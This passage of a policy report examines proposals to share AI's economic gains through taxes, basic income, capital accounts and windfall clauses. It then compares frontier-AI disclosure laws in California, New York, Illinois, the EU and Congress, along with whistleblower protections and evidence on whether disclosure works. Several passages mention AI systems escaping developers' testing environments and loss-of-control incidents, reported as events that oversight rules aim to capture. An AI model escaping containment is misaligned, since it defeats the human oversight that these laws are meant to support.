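The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care among the work the agency would fund, through grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and others. At a 3% rate, a company with $60 billion of AI revenue would pay $1.8 billion, enough to fund 36,000 jobs if each cost $50,000 a year. At the same rate and cost per job, funding a million jobs would require about $1.7 trillion of taxable revenue.

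The tax rates rise with unemployment. This is a kind of trigger rule, which a legislature passes now but which takes effect only when a stated, measurable condition is met. Unemployment is a convenient condition because the government publishes it every month, but the figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment rises by two percentage points while the share of people in the labour force falls by four, so a tax tied to unemployment would miss much of the damage. The tax could also rise in an ordinary recession, when AI had displaced nobody. Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger in its economic policy framework too, but also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

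Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because the developer may never see how much they are used. The bill would instead tax companies that deploy these models and use them to reduce workforce costs. Officials would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people, and Dynan and colleagues expect that separating AI from other causes of job loss will be especially hard. Even for other models, companies could manipulate token counts, so Casar has suggested measuring computing power too. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes audits in stages, from outside checks of token counts to inspections of the system itself.

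Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax on consumers, which works like a sales tax, but would exempt businesses. Without that exemption, a software firm would pay tax on the AI that helped write its program, a bank that bought the program would pay tax on its own AI use, and the bank's customers would bear both taxes. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that such taxes build up through the stages of production and that workers eventually bear much of the cost through lower wages. Casar wants nearly the opposite, a higher rate on large corporations than on individual users. Korinek and Lockwood have the better argument if the purpose is to raise revenue, but a tax meant to slow layoffs has to reach the businesses that make them.

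A single tax will struggle both to discourage AI use and to raise a lot of money. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax heavy enough to discourage use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI down. A 3% rate seems too low to save many jobs. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested the same rate on revenue from model use and called it a reasonable solution, although it was against his own economic interest.

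Warren's tax on data-centre energy would be easier to calculate, since electricity meters already record how much is used. But the tax, like one on computing power, would fall on training and research as well as on sales. Korinek and Lockwood liken a computing tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which would have to pay such a tax, though the company had no input into the analysis. Anthropic's framework lists taxes on tokens, computing or AI revenue as possibilities if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

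### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It is simple to run because nobody has to prove that AI took their job. Its main problem is cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. A 3% tax on AI revenue could raise $5 trillion only if that revenue reached about $170 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output.

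Paying $15,000 only to the roughly ten million workers displaced in the harshest scenario would cost around $150 billion. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, and some recipients might put off looking for work. Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would save money, but research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that it would shift support from many of the poor to childless, working-age people without disabilities. Anthropic lists basic income as an option only for its most severe scenario. Amodei has suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026).

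Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the first employment results from one of the largest American cash experiments in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). The experiment, which Sam Altman helped fund, enrolled 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Of these, 1,000 were chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

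The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points, and recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, a drop of 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. A lottery decided who got the money, so the payments almost certainly caused these differences.

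The experiment is much weaker evidence about permanent payments to everyone. Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. A permanent income would probably lead more people to cut their hours, and the taxes to fund it could discourage work further. The recipients were also too few to change local wages, rents or attitudes to work. If millions of people worked less, employers might have to raise pay, and some people would return to work. Dynan and colleagues note that a small drop in people's willingness to work may not matter much if AI leaves too few jobs for everyone who wants one.

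### Capital accounts

Anthropic would start with investment accounts for individuals, even while unemployment is near 5%. The federal government already puts $1,000 in an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make such accounts permanent and extend them to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and later to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move for a job. Funding could include stock in AI companies.

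Accounts take a long time to become useful. At the 4.5% a year that Norway's fund has earned after inflation and costs, $1,000 grows to about $2,200 in 18 years. An account would need about $333,000 to pay $15,000 a year at that return. Anthropic acknowledges that accounts alone cannot make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. Giving priority to exposed occupations would help affected workers sooner, but only if officials can predict which occupations AI will affect.

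A legislature must also decide how much control to give the owners. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, people hold claims on a public fund that they cannot sell, and the government converts the claims into a regular income in old age. In the other, each young adult receives shares in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market and can sell them at any time. Claims that cannot be sold protect people from bad financial decisions but may not feel like ownership. If the shares can be sold, someone could sell them all at 18 and have nothing left when they lose their job at 45. Under either design, a legislature would probably find it harder to take back money from personal accounts than to cut a payment it votes on every year, as Alaska's legislature does.

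### Computing instead of cash

OpenAI has proposed sharing AI itself. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a "Right to AI", meaning affordable, widely available AI and training in how to use it. *The Participation Economy* (2026), an OpenAI paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, suggests providing AI agents through schools, libraries and small-business programmes, and giving new businesses computing credits. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. A mechanic with a good idea could use them to build and market a product without hiring programmers.

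Cash is more flexible than computing credits, because people can spend it on rent or on computing. If taxpayers bought the credits from OpenAI, the policy would also send public money to an AI company instead of collecting a share of its gains. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares OpenAI's idea with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster in California. The state would pay for a public cluster's machines but would not depend on one company's prices and terms.

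Equal credits would not bring equal gains either. According to OpenAI, firms in the top tenth for AI use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. The company attributes the gap to training, tools and how firms organise work, as well as to access. A government could easily count tokens, but OpenAI says token use is not the economic outcome. It prefers to measure the cost of each dependable result, which would be much harder to audit.

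### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away a share of any future profits above a very high threshold. It needs no legislation, and the money can go to people in any country. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the idea with an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets. A company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

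Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year.

| Slice of profit | Amount in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Total | $3 trillion | 12.4% on average | $370.8 billion |

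This would come to about $45 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. At today's profits, a company would owe very little under the clause. Even one that earned the combined 2025 US profit of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, $414 billion, would owe only $2.9 billion. The low cost today makes it easier for a company to sign, and is why Korinek and Lockwood describe windfall clauses as a form of insurance.

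A public statement of intent would be hard to enforce, so the company would need to sign a contract with someone who has the right to sue, such as a foundation that would receive the money. That foundation would need access to the company's accounts and enough money for a long court case. Even then, the company could avoid making a profit by spending more, or move its best business into a new firm that hasn't signed the contract. A foundation that the company controlled might also agree to weaker terms.

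In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider the possibility that AI systems will run companies by themselves, reinvest nearly everything and report little profit. A clause based on profits would then pay almost nothing, however rich the companies became. For that case, they study a tax on the resources that the AI systems accumulate. They compare the problem to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value consumption today over consumption later.

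No frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted a windfall clause, and neither OpenAI's list of 20 ideas nor Anthropic's framework includes one. The closest precedent is probably OpenAI's former limit on investors' returns, which was 100 times the investment for its first backers. Anything above the limit would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but OpenAI dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, long before investors reached it. A windfall clause would need to survive the same kind of restructuring, probably over a longer period.

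### What people abroad would receive

Most national proposals would give nothing directly to people in other countries. Casar's bill would create American jobs, and neither Sanders's fund nor OpenAI's would pay foreigners abroad. Anthropic says its framework's principles are global, but its proposals cover only US policy. The company also points out that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, so many governments would struggle to deliver payments even if someone else supplied the money.

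OpenAI (2025) says its OpenAI for Countries programme helps other countries' governments build data centres and provides customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, in coordination with the US government. This could spread the use of AI, but a data centre or a chatbot does not give a country a share of OpenAI's profits.

Other governments can tax AI use within their own borders without waiting for an offer to share the gains. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* counts this as a main advantage of token taxes, which governments collect where people use a model rather than where a company hosts it. The Philippines already charges 12% value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies, and could use some of that money to help a translator in Manila who loses work to an American model. But Filipino customers would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices, so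 it would take less from American shareholders than it appears to.

International meetings have produced agreements on access and cooperation, but no commitment to share profits. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement that made narrowing digital divides a priority, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can raise or distribute money. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 took note of a non-binding charter on spreading access to AI. At that summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund, about 37 cents for each person in the world, to build skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries.

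## What must AI developers disclose now, and to whom?

Most AI disclosure laws aim to prevent disasters, so they produce far more information about dangerous models than about profits or jobs. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules took effect in August 2025. Congress has not passed a similar law, though members have introduced one detailed bill and outlined another.

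### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set the pattern for the other two states. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is classed as a large frontier developer and has many more obligations.

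Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Each company decides how strict its framework is, but must then follow it and publish and justify any significant change within 30 days.

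Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Most of the required information is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

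Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers normally send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including models the public has never seen. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as certain cases of theft or loss of control, within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, the office will produce a yearly report that combines the incidents without naming the companies.

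| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | What the public sees | What goes only to officials | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incidents, risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
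| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data, and sometimes of the framework and model reports | Full framework, model reports, incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

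New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original text chose which companies to cover by their spending on computing. The amendments replaced this with the $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the final law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences. One is the shorter reporting deadline. Another is that the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could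 therefore ask for more detail later without a new vote in the legislature.

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. Wilson Sonsini notes that the law takes effect in two stages, with the framework and audit duties in the second. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audit requirement.

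Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks compliance, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also hires the auditor. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. The Illinois law would change this only in part.

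### The European rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers many more models, including some that pose no danger of catastrophe. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Companies use the European Commission's template to list the web domains that supplied the most material, which for large companies means the top 10% by volume. These summaries are relevant to the argument that the public deserves a share of the gains from AI because it helped to create the technology. They can show that a newspaper's archive or a programmers' forum was used to train a model, but not how much of the model's value came from that source.

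Developers must also give technical information to businesses that build products on their models, and keep further documentation that regulators can request. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a new company with almost no sales would have the same duties as Google once it offered such a model in Europe.

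The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

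AI developers must disclose more to European officials than to Californian ones, but European law may require them to disclose less to the public. California law requires the same companies to publish their frameworks, so people in Europe can read them anyway. Fines are much larger in the EU, where a company with $60 billion in revenue would risk up to $1.8 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

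### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June. The new bill would bar states from imposing their own disclosure duties on the same subjects. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

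The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $100 million in yearly sales and a $2 billion research budget would have to publish a framework under the bill, but not under California's law. A laboratory with no sales would avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent.

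A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because training methods improve. If a company could one day build a model as dangerous as today's best with a tenth of the computing power, it would fall outside the law until Congress changed the thresholds.

Frameworks and model reports would be much the same as in California. Developers could redact them on similar grounds, but the Under Secretary would receive the full versions. A developer that released a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, for example to an intelligence agency, could delay publishing its report if it sent the Under Secretary a copy.

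The bill would also create a public register of large developers. An unlisted company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A listed company would have to name only owners of at least half, and many listed companies have no such owner. The register would therefore reveal a good deal about who stands to gain from OpenAI but very little about who stands to gain from Anthropic. However, securities law already requires people who own more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock to identify themselves.

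Outside auditors and verifiers would check the companies' claims. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework, and would publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. A very large developer would also need a verifier, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

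"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would make a political judgement as well as a technical one. Because the Under Secretary must write minimum standards for the assessments, officials answerable to an elected president could make some of that political judgement in advance.

Each violation of these disclosure duties could cost up to $1 million a day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Congress would receive every order. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million a day.

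On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revisions would extend reporting to near misses, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and let it issue corrective orders. Near misses could include a model's failed attempt to break out of a test environment, which the July bill might not cover because nobody lost control of the model. The July bill also lets developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier that wanted to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. Having the government assign evaluators would address that conflict of interest. Corrective orders would give officials a milder option than suspending a model.

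Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. (An unrelated Senate bill with the same abbreviation concerns AI models used by federal agencies.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The outline resembles the FRONTIER Act, except that it would let states add stricter rules. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the bill's text.

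None of these laws or bills would require a developer to disclose its profits or which jobs its customers are automating. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers, not AI developers, whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Without this disclosure, the public may not learn how fast AI is speeding up its own development until the resulting models go on sale.

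### If someone stole a model

Suppose that on a Monday morning, security staff at a very large AI developer discover that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The theft has not injured anyone so far.

Under California's SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft of its model's weights unless the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, because only then does it count as a critical safety incident. If the thief later used the model in an attack that injured people, the company would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering this, or tell an authority within 24 hours if more lives were in imminent danger. The theft might eventually appear in an anonymized yearly report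 to the public.

In Europe, a company that had signed the safety chapter of the code would have to tell the AI Office by Saturday, because the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code does not require the company to tell the public. A company that had not signed, such as Meta, would have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it could argue that this theft did not count, because the Act defines a serious incident by its effects on people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights, and the theft has had no such effects yet.

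The FRONTIER Act would set the earliest deadline. The company would have to report to the Under Secretary by Thursday morning, 72 hours after it had good reason to believe the theft had happened. State attorneys general who had signed up for the reports would receive a copy. If the theft put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell the police within 24 hours. The verifier could also ask for the records, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An emergency order could then stop the company from using its model, but it would not affect the thief's copy.

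Congress would get only anonymous, combined figures, in yearly reports due from January 2028. This fits poorly with how the sponsors presented the bill. In the week they introduced it, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and a statement in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, officials would learn of such an escape within days, but the reporting rules would not require anyone to tell the public which company was involved.

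Secrecy makes sense until the company has fixed the weakness, and publicity could also reveal to the thief how much the company knows. But none of the three regimes sets a date for publishing the details afterwards.

### Disclosure to investors

The public could still learn of a model's theft through a rule meant to protect investors. A company whose stock trades on an American exchange must publicly report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can postpone publication to protect national security or public safety. Anthropic, now a listed company, would probably have to report the theft of its best model. OpenAI would not have to under this rule, because it is not listed.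 Alphabet is listed, but it earns so much from advertising that it might reasonably conclude that a similar theft was not material.

Securities filings are also the best public source on AI companies' finances. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic's filing of 2 November showed $17 billion in quarterly revenue, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. These figures help to compare the taxes lawmakers have proposed. A tax on profits would probably have collected little or nothing from that quarter, while a 3% tax on revenue would have raised about $510 million.

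Investors can sue over material errors or omissions in a prospectus, so companies have a strong reason to be accurate. But the rules cover what matters to the share price. If a model put thousands of strangers at risk without threatening the company's income or exposing it to lawsuits, the company might have no duty to disclose it. A listed company also has little need to report how many of its customers' employees lost their jobs, unless this affects demand for its product.

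### Disclosure to investigators

Investigators can demand documents that no disclosure law requires. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

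The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include false claims about product safety. But it generally has to keep the material it collects confidential, so the public usually sees the evidence only if the agency sues, settles or publishes a report. The agency also chooses whom to investigate and when to stop, so its subpoenas can't replace an annual disclosure duty for every developer.

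### Staff who speak up

Regulators may never hear of an incident if a company hides it or decides it doesn't count. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Their letter also mentioned several whistleblowers. When only a company's staff can use a model, they may be the only people able to correct the company's account.

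SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois also requires confidential channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety.

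Neither part of SB 53 protects an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, do protect people who go public if regulators fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act had an industry-wide section on whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act left it out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd because the bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. Employees could report incidents too, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar criticism.

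A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a safety report from a breach of confidence. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

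The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

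The public accounts do not establish who is right, which depends on what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and whether it had treated similar cases the same way. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could have discouraged other staff.

SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is correct, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. When an outside evaluator works with a company voluntarily, it normally learns only what the company agrees to share. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have to give its licensed verifier access to staff as well as records. But the July bill does not protect employees from retaliation if they tell the verifier something the company wanted to keep secret.

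## Does mandatory disclosure work, and what should stay secret?

With most disclosure laws, lawmakers expect companies to behave better once the facts are public, without being ordered to make safer products. For that to happen, the information must be true, someone must read it and be able to act on it, and the company must respond. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this sequence an action cycle and use it to explain why some disclosure rules succeed and others fail.

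Mandatory disclosure of restaurant hygiene worked in Los Angeles County. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat and can go elsewhere. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

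State rules on disclosing medical errors had little success. Experts may need a long investigation to decide whether an error caused a death, and often few people saw what happened. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead. In an emergency, they may be unable to choose their hospital.

An AI developer's safety framework is more like the hospital report card. The company writes it, and in California and New York no inspector checks it. Customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities. The people a model could harm may not be customers. If hackers used one to shut down a city's water supply, residents who weren't customers couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Regulators, journalists, investors and insurers are more likely to read a framework and be able to act on it.

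### The record in other industries

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. The best-known success is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Factories must report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year, but the programme does not require them to release less. Reported releases fell by 58% between 1988 and 2005.

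*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviews later studies and concludes that most of this fall did not reflect a real reduction in pollution. For example, factories released less on their own sites but passed the waste to other companies. Early studies also found that actual releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported figure. It is hard to know how much of the decline the programme caused. Only factories that had to report supplied data, so, as *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out, researchers had no other factories to compare them with.

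The programme also measured the weight of chemicals released, when it should have measured the risk to health. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, found that when state governments circulated the raw figures, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but health risks hardly changed. This can happen when a factory cuts 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent but still releases 10 pounds of a potent carcinogen. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms similarly reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce their most harmful ones.

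Companies can also shift harmful activity to operations that a disclosure law doesn't cover. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) describes companies that owned some power plants large enough to have to report their carbon dioxide emissions and others below the threshold. Emission rates fell at the plants that had to report and rose by 25% to 60% at the others. AI laws have thresholds too, so a developer might do risky work on a model just below the limit. But this is probably harder for AI developers than it was for power companies, because the most capable models usually need the most computing power.

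Drinking water is a more encouraging case. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on water quality. Customers found the reports confusing and could rarely switch supplier, but a study cited in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* found that violations fell by as much as 40%. Suppliers may have feared a public outcry, or found problems sooner because they had to collect the figures. AI developers might likewise discover faults while preparing a risk report, even if few outsiders read it.

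Disclosure doesn't help if the information is false and nobody checks it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Companies can also disclose too much. After the law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. An AI developer could similarly list one serious risk among 50 trivial ones, making it easy to miss.

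Disclosure seems to work best with legal consequences behind it. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Shoppers mostly ignore the warnings, but the threat of lawsuits has led companies to change their products.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their main AI models. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves.

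| Company or group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Average of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |

The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators in 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not strictly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some companies did disclose less, even allowing for the new indicators. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

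The index is a useful baseline because the researchers finished it just before California's SB 53 took effect. It records whether a company has disclosed something, which doesn't prove that the disclosure is true. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

No published study has established how well companies comply with SB 53 or the EU code as a whole. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how developers change their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to justify each material change, and the EU code requires a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu collected every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of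 a revision would learn of each important change.

Companies' own accounts described 64% of the changes only vaguely or not at all, split about evenly between the two. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to identify a weakening than a strengthening. For example, Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly as AI research speeding up to twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version of the definition referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened".

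Companies identified no more of their changes after SB 53 took effect than before, though Zhu compared only three revisions from before and five from after. xAI made 44 important changes between December 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. This does not prove that xAI broke the law, because SB 53 does not define a material change and a court may define it differently than Zhu did.

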